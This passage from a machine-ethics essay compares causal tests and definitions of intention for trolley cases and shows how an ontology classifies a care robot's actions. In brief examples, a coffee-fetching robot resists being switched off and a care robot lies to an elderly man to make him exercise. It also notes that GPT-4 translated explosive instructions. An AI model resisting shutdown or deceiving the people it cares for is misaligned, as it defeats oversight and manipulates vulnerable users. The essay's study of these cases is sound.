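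The larger problem is that the program can leave out only the agent's own actions. When it evaluates Alice's plan, it treats Carl's shot as an outside event, like the advance of the trolley. The shot stays in every version of the history and Dan dies in all of them, so Alice's plan passes. The do-no-harm principle rules out a plan in which one person uses two sufficient means, but permits the plans of two people who use one each.

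### Tracing an effect back to its causes

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in response to this problem in the law of liability. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without that condition. Alice's shot, Dan's position and the absence of any obstacle were together enough to kill Dan, and the other two conditions would not have been enough without the shot, so her shot was a cause. Carl's shot was also a cause because it was a necessary element of another sufficient set.

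Sarmiento and colleagues turned the test into a definition that a program can apply to a model with actions and outside events. The program works backwards:

1. It finds a smallest set of facts that was enough to make the result true.
2. For each of these facts, it finds the event that last made it true. The fact must have been false just before that event and must have stayed true afterwards.
3. If that event was an outside one, the program asks what triggered it and repeats the search.
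4. It stops at an agent's action, or at the beginning of the model.

Suppose both factories start at the same time. The village has no water because the treatment plant failed, and the plant failed because a discharge of wastewater raised pollution too high. Two sets of facts were each enough to trigger the discharge. One contains only the wastewater from the speaker factory, and the other contains the wastewater from the medicine factory and the breakdown of its treatment system. The program traces the discharge back to both sets and identifies both factories as causes.

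If the speaker factory starts first, its discharge brings the pollution to the threshold. The medicine factory later triggers another discharge, but the pollution is already too high, so that discharge does not make anything true that was false before. Tracing the causes back from the village therefore leads only to the speaker factory.

The same requirement causes a problem in the trolley case. The five were alive at the start and stayed alive, so no event during the story made that fact true. The program therefore traces their survival to the initial state of the model rather than to the pull, although it does trace the man's death to the pull. If Rescue means causing non-death, as it does in Lindner's ontology, the program would label the pull a killing but not a rescue. Sarmiento and colleagues leave the relation "prevent" for future work.

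Berreby and colleagues had already defined a relation for prevention. In their model, an event prevents an outside event if it removes one of the conditions the outside event needed, all the other conditions hold, and the outside event doesn't happen. The pull removes the condition that the lever is on the right, which had to hold for the trolley to reach the five, so it prevents their deaths. Because the other conditions must hold, a driver who stops his car has not prevented a collision if nobody was on the road to collide with. A program could use the NESS test to find what an action brought about and this relation to find what it prevented, although someone would have to adapt the relation to models in which several events happen at once.

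Wright wanted to settle what caused an injury before asking who was responsible for it. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate the difference with an electric circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A man receives a shock if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. One person closes the second switch. A moment later, another closes the third while someone else turns on the power. Under the NESS test, closing the second switch and closing the third both caused the shock, even though the second was already closed when the third was closed. The order might seem to excuse the person who acted later, but Sarmiento and colleagues treat it as a question of responsibility.

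### Holding other facts fixed

According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions of actual causation are the most influential. Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with *structural equations*, each of which determines the value of one variable from the values of others. To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates the other variables. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) recommends this approach for modelling the security of systems, partly because replacing an equation is so simple.

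Roughly, the definition has three conditions. First, the supposed cause and its effect must both have happened. Second, the effect would not have happened if the cause had been different, possibly with some other facts held fixed. Third, the cause must not include anything unnecessary. The definition differs from the but-for test in allowing other facts to be held fixed. In a later version, Halpern allows them to be held only at the values they actually had.

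When the speaker factory starts first in the factory example, the model needs a variable for whether the medicine factory's waste *pushed* the lake to the threshold. It didn't, because the lake had already reached it. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose the speaker factory had never started, the lake stays below the threshold and the village keeps its water, so the speaker factory was a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way doesn't show the medicine factory to be a cause. Without the extra variable, the model would treat the two factories alike, so the result depends on how finely the modeller describes the process.

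The imagined situation is strange, however, because a large amount of untreated waste flows into a clean lake and the pollution somehow stays below the threshold. Sarmiento and colleagues quote Halpern acknowledging this difficulty in a similar example: "I am sort of violating the way the world works." They reject the approach partly for this reason. They also think that deciding which facts one may hold fixed is a policy choice, which a factual inquiry should avoid.

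Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, give an equivalent definition that doesn't mention replacing equations. They build on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a statement about what would have happened is true if it holds in the situations most similar to the actual one. In their version, a situation consists of facts and causal rules, from which a program can compute similarity. In their example, a certain key makes a video game character jump. If the player had pressed the key, the character *might* have jumped. He *would* have jumped only if the rule connecting the key to the jump had also stayed in force, because a situation in which the rule fails and he stands still is at least as similar to the actual one as a situation in which he jumps. This shows that interventions aren't necessary,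 but it probably won't satisfy Sarmiento and colleagues, because imagining a change to the causal rules is still imagining that the world works differently.

For Alice and Carl, Halpern's later version gives a slightly different kind of answer from the NESS test. Changing Alice's shot alone doesn't save Dan, but changing both shots does, so the cause is the pair of shots and each shot is part of it. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing systems with several autonomous agents, proves that the two tests pick out the same factors in *monotone* models, where adding a factor can help bring about the outcome but never undo it. The proof doesn't cover a light switch that goes off at the second flip.

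Unlike the NESS test, which only determines whether a factor is a cause, the Halpern–Pearl approach also offers a measure of responsibility. The measure is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one being assessed. Alice scores 1/2 because only Carl's shot would have to change. A member of a ten-person firing squad would score 1/10 if every bullet was lethal.

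### Whether the action was a killing

The tests disagree about the cases as follows. "Halpern" refers to his later version, with the extra variable for the factories.

| Action and effect | But-for | NESS, as Sarmiento and colleagues define it | Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull and the man's death | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The pull and the survival of the five | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
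| Alice's shot and Dan's death | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The speaker factory, starting first, and the loss of water | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| The medicine factory, starting later, and the loss of water | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

If Kill means causing death, Alice killed Dan under the NESS test but not under the but-for test. Under Halpern's version, the answer depends on whether the ontology counts part of a cause as a cause. Choosing a causal test is therefore part of the moral decision, because a ban on killing could apply to Alice in one program and not in another, even if both use the same definition of Kill and the same moral rules.

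The definition also has to cover cases where another person's choice comes between an action and its outcome. In an example from Berreby and colleagues, John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. They count Pat as causing the harm and John as *enabling* it, because Pat was free not to act. If Kill requires causing a death, then an informer who only enables one does not count as killing. A programmer who finds this too lenient can create a separate type for helping someone to kill, which seems better than broadening Kill to include it.

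The but-for question is still worth asking, because the answer can matter morally even when it doesn't settle what caused what. Berreby and colleagues first establish a causal link and then ask further questions. Would the outcome have occurred if the agent had chosen differently and everything else had stayed the same? Could anything else have led to it? Was it unavoidable before she acted, and did she make it unavoidable? If a driver kills someone crossing a motorway on foot, and the next car would certainly have hit him, people may blame the driver less. They are much less willing to excuse a gangster who says that another member of the gang would have carried out the murder anyway. A program that stores the cause separately from the answers to these questions can treat the two cases differently while still recording that both the driver and the gangster killed someone.

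Researchers have not settled on one test for causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and notes that some philosophers now argue for several concepts of causation. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) offers a general definition that applies to both structural equations and Lewis's kind of counterfactuals. It lets the user choose which "witnesses" (the conditions under which one tests for dependence) are permitted.

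The trolley in the planning model jumps from one place to the next, but real trolleys move and real lakes fill continuously. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) defines actual causes for models that combine separate actions with continuous change, and shows that the definition agrees with a modified but-for test. The result covers only scenarios in which actions happen one after another, so it would apply to Alice and Carl only if they acted in turn. According to the paper, such a definition can be shown to match intuition only through examples, if at all. A programmer should therefore test a candidate definition on cases like the ones in the table before connecting it to a moral rule.

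### When the agent does nothing

If the bystander leaves the lever alone, five people die. The do-no-harm principle permits this, and would also permit a robot to watch a child drown, because a plan with no actions has none that could be left out to prevent the harm.

Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. A plan fails this principle if it ends in a harm that another available plan would have avoided. Doing nothing fails because pulling would have saved the five, and pulling fails because doing nothing would have saved the man. The bystander has no permissible option because the principle applies to each harm separately, without weighing one against another.

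Neither principle describes what the bystander did when she did nothing. The but-for test could, since the five would have lived if she had pulled the lever. But by the same test, countless other people who didn't pull it also seem to be causes, including those asleep in another country.

Berreby and colleagues limit this by tying every omission to a particular action. An agent omits an action only if she could have performed it at that moment and didn't. The sleeper abroad had no lever within reach and so omitted nothing. An omission leaves the world as it is, but the model treats it as causing the opposite of what the omitted action would have caused. Failing to pull the lever causes it to stay on the right, which sends the trolley down the right track and kills the five. The program can then trace their deaths back to the omission, just as it traces the man's death back to the pull.

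A programmer using this model must decide whether Kill covers omissions. If it does, the bystander kills one person by pulling and five by standing still, and a ban on killing no longer favours either choice. A separate type, such as Let Die, preserves the distinction between killing and letting die, which matters in many moral theories. Berreby and colleagues take no position on whether the distinction matters morally, but they model actions and omissions separately so that a moral theory can treat them differently.

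In the footbridge case, the agent could save the five by pushing the big man into the path of the trolley. An agent who refuses has therefore caused five deaths by omission, just like the bystander who leaves the lever alone. Anyone who thinks the refusal is right must either keep omissions out of the definition of Kill or accept that some killings are permissible.

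## Recording the agent's reason and deciding whether it matters

An action model can show that the bystander's pull killed one man and saved five people, but not which of these was her aim. Lindner's record stores that information under forReasons. A program needs a way to fill in this entry, and its programmer has to decide whether a moral verdict should depend on it.

### Goals, justifications and causes

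The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative* reasons, which favour an action, from *motivating* reasons, for which someone acts. The danger to the five people is a normative reason to pull the lever, and it would be one even if the bystander hadn't noticed them. If she pulls the lever to get rid of the man on the side track, their danger still favours pulling it, but it isn't why she does so. The forReasons entry records her motivating reason.

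Some work in machine ethics uses the word "reason" in the normative sense. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, treats reasons as facts that speak in favour of acting, and stores them as rules. A red light, for example, is a reason to stop. If the danger of a flood is a reason to rescue villagers, Muskalla's method can derive the further rule that cracks in the dam upstream are a reason to reinforce it. A robot that reinforced the dam only to impress its owner would comply with this rule, because the rule doesn't mention the robot's goal. In Lindner's record, the cracks would belong under inContext.

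An action can also be what an agent ought to do to achieve a goal without being morally right. Max ought to mingle with the crowd if he wants to evade arrest, although it may be morally wrong for him to evade arrest. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (Yan and He, 2025) takes this example from the philosopher Stephen Finlay. The paper's logic ranks outcomes morally, without regard to the agent's goal, and then selects the best of those that achieve the goal.

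A desire can cause behaviour without being the reason for it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis plans to kill his uncle. Driving to the uncle's house, he gets so agitated about the plan that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's wish to kill his uncle caused the death, but he didn't run the pedestrian over in order to fulfil it. A program that filled forReasons with whatever desire caused a movement would wrongly record that wish as his reason.

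### Why the planner's goal is too coarse

For a planning program, the simplest reason to record is the goal it was given, such as men = alive in the lever model. This record is also fairly trustworthy, because the program searched for a plan that would reach that goal.

The goal applies to the whole plan, but each record describes a single action. Suppose a robot has to save five people and deliver a parcel. If the program copies the full goal into every record, it will report that the robot pulled the lever partly to deliver the parcel.

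The opposite problem is that the entry leaves out sub-goals. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If the entry for each of these steps is just "coffee", it omits the sub-goal of staying switched on, which would interest a moral judge most.

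An earlier system let the modeller list the intended consequences of each action separately. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, require only that the action itself also be intended and that it causally influence everything on its list. This solves the problem with the parcel, but someone has to write the lists. In one of their examples, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. Mr Smith believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. The list contains only the lie and his health, although the robot also relied on his false belief. To find such intermediate steps, a program needs a test for means.

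### Deleting an effect from the plan

Lindner and colleagues count a fact as a means to a goal if the plan reaches the goal, but would no longer do so if one deleted that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions. Those actions stay in the plan and keep their other effects.

In the footbridge model, the push changes the big man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". The trolley then kills the five if he is still on the bridge. If we delete "dead on the track" from the effects of the push, he stays on the bridge and the five die. His death on the track is therefore a means to saving them.

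In the lever case, deleting the man's death leaves the five alive, so his death was not a means. But the test barely applies here, because the death is an effect of the trolley's advance, not of the pull. Read literally, the definition deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, so a harm produced only by an outside event can never count as a means.

This goes wrong in a variant by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which the side track loops back to the main track. The trolley will reach the five people unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. If the modeller again treats the collision as an effect of the trolley's advance, and not of the pull, the test can't delete the collision from the pull's effects. It therefore doesn't show that the rescue depends on hitting the man.

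The obvious fix is to delete the effects of outside events too. In the loop case, deleting the collision lets the trolley carry on and kill the five, so the collision was a means. In the ordinary lever case, deleting the man's death leaves him alive on the side track and the five alive on the main one, so his death still doesn't count as a means.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

The deletion test shows what a plan depends on, whatever the agent believes or wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the agent's beliefs and preferences instead. They imagine that she could have an outcome without doing anything for it, and ask whether she would still act. Roughly, someone who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables *O* if, for some alternative *b*,

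EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed at the values that *a* would give it),

and no smaller set would do. EU is expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are.

Suppose the bystander's preferences match the utilities in the planning model, where pulling gives a total of 4. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 5 + 1 = 6, so she would no longer pull. She therefore intends to affect whether they survive. If the man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1 − 5 = −6 and she would still pull, so his death is a side effect.

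An agent can also have several goals. In another example, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella. Ignoring the risk of prison, each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing each death separately would suggest that he intended neither. He loses his motive only if both deaths are guaranteed, so the smallest set that passes the test contains both, and the definition counts him as intending to affect each death.

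The results an agent counts as intending also depend on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the job is compared with not working, he intends both results. If it is compared with another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way. A program therefore has to record which alternatives it used.

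The definition still has to distinguish the outcome an agent hopes for from the one that occurs. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the agent intends the best outcome she considers possible.

Ward and colleagues found a fault in this last step. Imagine a recommendation algorithm that earns utility when a user watches videos. It earns even more when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues' definition accounts for the circumstances in which an outcome occurs, and under it an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision causes.

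They also propose a test for systems whose goals nobody wrote down, such as agents that learn from rewards. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. One agent learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had practised with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

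The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches only when it gains by switching. These are strong assumptions to make about a chatbot. For a learned agent, the forReasons entry is therefore inferred from evidence and should be labelled as an inference.

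### Double effect as a program

Applying the *doctrine of double effect* requires all of this information. Under this moral theory, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

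The planning paper by Lindner and colleagues turns the doctrine into five conditions, all of which a plan must meet:

| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the big man |
|---|---|---|
| No action in the plan has a negative value | Met: the pull is worth 0 | Not met: the push is worth −1 |
| At least one goal is good | Met: the survival of the five is worth 5 | Met, for the same reason |
| No goal is bad | Met | Met |
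| No harm is a means to a goal | Met: the plan works without the man's death | Not met: the plan fails without "dead on the track" |
| The final state has a positive total utility | Met: −1 + 5 = 4 | Met: −1 + 5 = 4 |

The pull is therefore permissible and the push is not. The program can give two explanations for the verdict on the push, although one is just the −1 that the modeller assigned to pushing.

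These conditions are cruder than the doctrine. For example, the ban on harmful means has no exceptions, so if losing a leg counts as a harm, a surgeon could not amputate one to save the patient's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses amputation to show that the doctrine doesn't treat every intended harm as wrong. A programmer could limit the condition to grave harms such as death, or make an exception when the patient consents.

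The encyclopedia also explains that plausible versions require the agent to minimise harm and look for less harmful alternatives, but the program's conditions don't include this requirement. If the bystander could save everyone by signalling the trolley to stop, the pull would still meet those conditions.

The condition on total utility has a different problem, because it counts outcomes the agent had no control over. If the model also contained ten people whom a flood had already killed, at −1 each, the total after the pull would be −6. The program would forbid the pull, although doing nothing would leave the total at −14. HERA avoided this by adding up only the consequences the action caused.

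According to the encyclopedia, Anscombe is among the philosophers who hold an absolute version of the doctrine of double effect and deny that it permits turning the trolley.

### Did she intend the death?

Philippa Foot raised a difficulty for double effect in a 1967 paper. A party of explorers is trapped in a cave with the water rising, and a fat man is stuck in the entrance. They have dynamite, and they might claim that if they blew him up, his death would be only a foreseen result. Foot imagines them saying, "We didn't want to kill him ... only to blow him into small pieces" (reprinted in a teaching worksheet by Women in Parenthesis, 2020). She thought that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would struggle to say how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*.

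The person on the footbridge has a better excuse than the explorers. She needed the big man's body to stop the trolley, and if he had survived the collision, her plan would still have worked. The planning model doesn't show this because "dead on the track" combines the man's death with his position. Suppose we use two variables, one for where he is and one for whether he is alive. The push moves him to the track and kills him, and the trolley kills the five only if he is still on the bridge. If we delete his death, his body still blocks the trolley and the five survive, so his death is no longer a means. If the modeller also gives pushing a value of 0, the same as pulling, the push meets all five conditions.

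The tests that guarantee an outcome have the same difficulty. If the big man were about to die of a heart attack on the bridge, the agent would still have to push him to save the five, so by these tests she doesn't intend his death. For the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer depends on the model's variables. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, she intends the death. They suggest that the simpler model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting him without killing him. But then a robot could get a more lenient verdict just by having a more detailed model of the collision.

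One might count any harm that is certain to follow from a means as a means itself. The man's death would then count as a means in the push, but also in the pull, because moving the lever to the left is a means to saving the five and, in the model, his death is certain to follow from it. A narrower rule could count a harm only when using the means is the same thing as causing the harm. This works for the explorers, since blowing a man to pieces is killing him, but not for the push, since stopping a trolley with someone's body isn't the same thing as killing him.

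Another option is to accept that the agent doesn't intend the death and object to something she does intend. Being hit by a trolley is bad for the big man even if he survives, so the modeller could count the collision as a harm. The push is then impermissible because the collision is a means. The drawback is that this explains the verdict by an injury, when people object to the killing.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a more thorough change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he singled out cases in which an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves her purpose, and this harms them. Neither the harm nor anything very close to it has to be useful to her. The person on the footbridge involves the big man in this way, while the bystander at the lever has no use for the man on the side track. To implement this distinction,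 a programmer could label each variable with the person it concerns and check whether any means concerns someone whom the plan harms.

This would change a verdict that HERA gave. In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. Lindner and colleagues report that throwing him overboard is permissible under their version of double effect. In the model, the others are saved by the lighter boat, not by his death, and he would have drowned anyway, so the but-for test doesn't attribute his death to the crew. On Quinn's account, the crew uses him to save the others, which needs a stronger justification than harming him as a side effect would, though it could still be justified.

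Quinn's distinction seems to me the best of these repairs for a program, because it doesn't depend on separating a death from a collision. It has trouble with self-sacrifice, however. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades involves himself in just this way, yet people admire him. Consent may make the difference. The University of Maryland lecture notes *The Doctrine of Double Effect* give a Kantian version of the doctrine, which forbids using a person merely as a means, without consent. The soldier consents, unlike someone whom a comrade shoves onto the grenade. Killing in self-defence is harder to explain this way, since attackers rarely consent. According to the encyclopedia, the problem of closeness still has no clear resolution.

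### What people infer about intentions

Whatever the right theory is, people's moral judgements seem to be connected with what they think an agent intended. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* with 100 participants recruited online. The participants read stories in which a man called Hank turns a trolley from a main track onto a side track. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother. The researchers used all 11 combinations with a single person on at least one track.

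For each story, participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he threw it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill the people on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether they thought Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

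Participants found it more permissible for Hank to turn the trolley when doing so saved more people and killed fewer. Killing his brother seemed worse to them than killing a stranger when the number of lives saved was the same. In every combination, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill, although his action had both effects. They were most inclined to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he turned the trolley towards his brother.

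The researchers compared these answers with the predictions of a computer model. The model starts with various desires that Hank might have, computes what he would do and intend given each of them, and keeps those that fit his action. It then combines an intention score, based on the probability that he intended harm and weighted 0.8, with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, weighted 0.2. With the published settings, raising the probability of harmful intent from 10% to 50% lowers the intention score from about 0.80 to 0.20. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with fewer adjustable parameters reached 0.95.

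The correlations are high, but they come from averages over only 11 combinations, and the researchers had several parameters to adjust. The experiment also used only the ordinary side track, so it doesn't test what people think about harming someone as a means, as in the loop and footbridge cases.

It also doesn't show that judgements about intention came first. Joshua Knobe and others have found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people may be tempted to say that she intended the workman's death, but not to say the same of a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people, even if the death plays the same causal role in both cases. A programmer who fills the forReasons entry with people's opinions about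 intentions could therefore be collecting moral verdicts without realising it.

### Does the reason affect what she may do?

Thomson held that the intention with which someone would act is irrelevant to whether she may do so. Heuer (2015) sets out the disagreement over this claim in *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*. Those on Thomson's side still think intentions matter, because they show whether the agent is a good person, or how much praise or blame she deserves. T. M. Scanlon similarly argues in *Moral Dimensions* that an agent's reasons bear on the quality of her deliberation, but usually not on whether the act was permissible.

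The bystander who hates the man on the side track supports their view. To decide whether she may pull the lever, it seems she should look at who is on the tracks, not at her own motives. Yet Lindner and colleagues' conditions would forbid her to pull it if her goal is the man's death, because her plan would then have a bad goal and no good one, even though its effects would be the same as a well-meaning bystander's.

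Supporters of double effect can point to Anscombe's contrast between killing the innocent as a means and attacking a military target. Many people think only the second is permissible, even if the same number of civilians will die. Intentions also guide what someone does next. If the civilians moved away, a pilot who was trying to kill them would have a reason to follow them. The encyclopedia suggests a similar reading of Aquinas, on which someone who aims to kill in self-defense will fight more viciously than he needs to.

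Thomson's side can reply that this makes an intention useful for predicting behaviour, and that the behaviour is what matters. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a case in which one person is on the main track and five are on a side track, which has a second switch leading to an empty track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, and the researchers expect people to find this permissible only if the agent also intends to throw the second. Her intention clearly matters, but perhaps only because we can use it to predict whether the five will die. A program could reach the same verdict by evaluating her whole plan, without any information about why she wants to save anyone.

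Kantians, who judge an act together with its purpose, can reply that the hateful bystander may pull the lever to save the five but not to get rid of the man. The usual objection is that people can't choose their motives on demand. This objection is weaker for a planning robot, because its programmer can replace one goal with another. The robot would make the same movement with either goal.

I find Thomson and Scanlon more convincing about the lever, since the five have the same claim to be rescued no matter who is standing beside it. But as Heuer points out, people on their side tend not to consider how intentions might affect permissibility other than through double effect. Lying is probably one example. Ward and colleagues note that the traditional definition of a lie includes an intention to deceive, so applying a rule against lying requires considering what the speaker is trying to do.

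The dispute has practical consequences for the record. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the part of the program that decides permissibility should normally ignore forReasons. The entry is still worth keeping, because a robot whose goal was to kill the man needs repair even if its pull was permissible. Kantians need the purpose as part of the input to the verdict. Double effect needs the goal too, but it also needs the means and the side effects, which a single entry for the goal doesn't provide. A more useful record would separate them:

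| | Pull to save the five | Pull to get rid of the man | Push to save the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The five are alive | The man is dead | The five are alive |
| Means | The lever is on the left | The lever and the trolley are on the left | The big man is on the track |
| Foreseen side effect | The man is dead | The five are alive | The big man is dead |

The last column uses the model with separate variables for the big man's position and his death. Anyone who thinks the agent on the footbridge intended to kill him would move his death up a row. A program should therefore store the test and model it used along with these entries, so that someone who disagrees with the verdict can see where the classification came from.

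## Defining action types and classifying an action

A program that has worked out an action's context, effects and reason still has not classified it as a type that a moral rule could use. In the planning model by Lindner and colleagues, the deontological verdict depends on the number the modeller gives to each command. If another modeller calls pushing a man onto a track "lean forward" and gives it 0 instead of −1, the model permits it, although the effect is the same.

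Lindner's later proposal to attach the value to a type of action removes this fault only if the program can recognise a killing from the facts, whatever the modeller called it. This requires defining killing in a language that a machine can process, and much of the difficulty lies in the definitions.

### The notation

OWL takes its definitions from description logic, which builds complicated classes out of simple ones. The trolley case needs only a few symbols:

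| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊑ B | Every A is a B | Drown ⊑ Kill: every drowning of a person is a killing |
| A ≡ B | A and B have exactly the same members | Kill ≡ ∃causes.Death |
| A ⊓ B | Whatever is both A and B | Kill ⊓ Rescue: actions that are both |
| A ⊔ B | Whatever is A or B or both | Kill ⊔ Rescue: actions that are at least one |
| ¬A | Whatever is not A | ¬Kill: everything except killings |
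| ∃causes.A | Whatever causes at least one A | ∃causes.Death: whatever causes a death |
| ∀causes.A | Whatever causes nothing except As | ∀causes.¬Death: whatever causes no death |

From Kill ⊑ ∃causes.Death, a reasoner can infer that every killing caused a death, but it can't use the fact that an action caused a death to classify it as a killing. For that, it needs Kill ≡ ∃causes.Death, or a separate statement that whatever causes a death is a killing.

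### From the command to the labels

*actions* needs two files. One is the ontology, which a user can write in Protégé, a free ontology editor. The other contains the action model and the plan, written in the programming language Prolog. Outside events have numbers instead of names, and the number determines when the event happens, so the man dies if the pull comes first in the plan.

After computing what the pull caused, the program writes an OWL class called Action0. In the symbols above, it looks like this:

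Action0 ≡ pull ⊓ ∃inContext.(¬dead5 ⊓ ¬dead1 ⊓ ¬left) ⊓ ∃causes.(dead1 ⊓ left ⊓ ¬dead5) ⊓ ∃forReasons.¬dead5

"dead1" is the class of situations in which the man on the side track is dead, and "dead5" is the class in which the five are dead. All the effects are inside one pair of brackets, so Action0 causes a single outcome with three features.

For the people on these tracks, one could write Lindner's definitions of Kill and Rescue as follows:

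- Kill ≡ ∃causes.(dead1 ⊔ dead5)
- Rescue ≡ ∃causes.(¬dead1 ⊔ ¬dead5)

The outcome of Action0 belongs to dead1, so it also belongs to "dead1 or dead5", and Action0 falls under Kill. The outcome doesn't belong to dead5, so Action0 also falls under Rescue. It falls under pull because "pull" is part of its description. A typical reasoner reaches such conclusions by trying to construct a counterexample, which for Kill would be an action that belongs to Action0 but not to Kill. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the reasoner classifies Action0 under Kill.

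The program also labels the whole plan, here as Rescue, Kill and plan. Neither definition contains the word "pull", so renaming the command would change only the label "pull". A modeller could still reintroduce the old fault by writing a command into the ontology, such as by stating that every push is wrong.

Action0 is a class, although the bystander pulled the lever only once. Any other action with the same name, context, effects and reason would belong to the same class and get the same labels. This seems right for a moral program, because it rules out judging two people differently when nothing in the record distinguishes them. But the record has no entry for who acted or when. Suicide has to be defined as an act whose agent and victim are the same person, and breaking a promise as an act whose agent made the promise. With this record, a modeller can include such facts only by adding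 special-purpose ones, such as "the agent promised", to the context.

The earlier light switch example, which showed the role of context, shouldn't count as a result of the program because the documentation contains contradictory outputs for it. A run on the whole plan labels the first flip TurnOn, but a query about that flip alone returns TurnOff.

### A robot locks a ward door

A constructed example shows what each part of the record contributes. A care robot stands outside a hospital ward at night. Inside are a cupboard of medicines and a confused patient, Ms Adler, who tends to wander towards a steep staircase. The robot locks the door. Suppose that the ontology defines three types:

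- Confine ≡ ∃inContext.¬agreed ⊓ ∃causes.shutIn
- Protect ≡ ∃causes.safe ⊓ ∃forReasons.safe
- SecureBuilding ≡ ∃causes.secure ⊓ ∃forReasons.secure

Confining Ms Adler means making her unable to leave when she hasn't agreed to it. Protecting her means keeping her safe and acting for that purpose. Securing the building means keeping thieves out and acting for that purpose.

In the starting case, Ms Adler hasn't agreed to anything. She gets up during the night, finds the door locked and goes back to bed. If the robot hadn't locked it, she would have fallen down the stairs. The robot's goal was to prevent that, so its record is:

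Action0 ≡ lock ⊓ ∃inContext.(¬agreed ⊓ safe) ⊓ ∃causes.(shutIn ⊓ safe ⊓ secure) ⊓ ∃forReasons.safe

The reasoner finds that this is a case of Confine and of Protect. The lock also kept the medicines secure, but the robot didn't turn it for that purpose, so SecureBuilding doesn't apply. The table shows what happens if one part of the record changes and the rest stays the same:

| What changes | Confine | Protect | SecureBuilding |
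|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting case) | Inferred | Inferred | Not inferred |
| Context: Ms Adler has agreed to the locked door | Not inferred | Inferred | Not inferred |
| Effects: she sleeps all night, so the lock prevents no fall | Inferred | Not inferred | Not inferred |
| Reason: the robot locks the door to keep thieves out | Inferred | Not inferred | Inferred |
| Name: the command is "slide bolt" | Inferred | Inferred | Not inferred |

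The robot makes the same movement in every row. Whatever rule combines the labels would have to determine whether it is permissible for a robot to confine someone to protect her, but the labels alone raise some doubts about the definitions.

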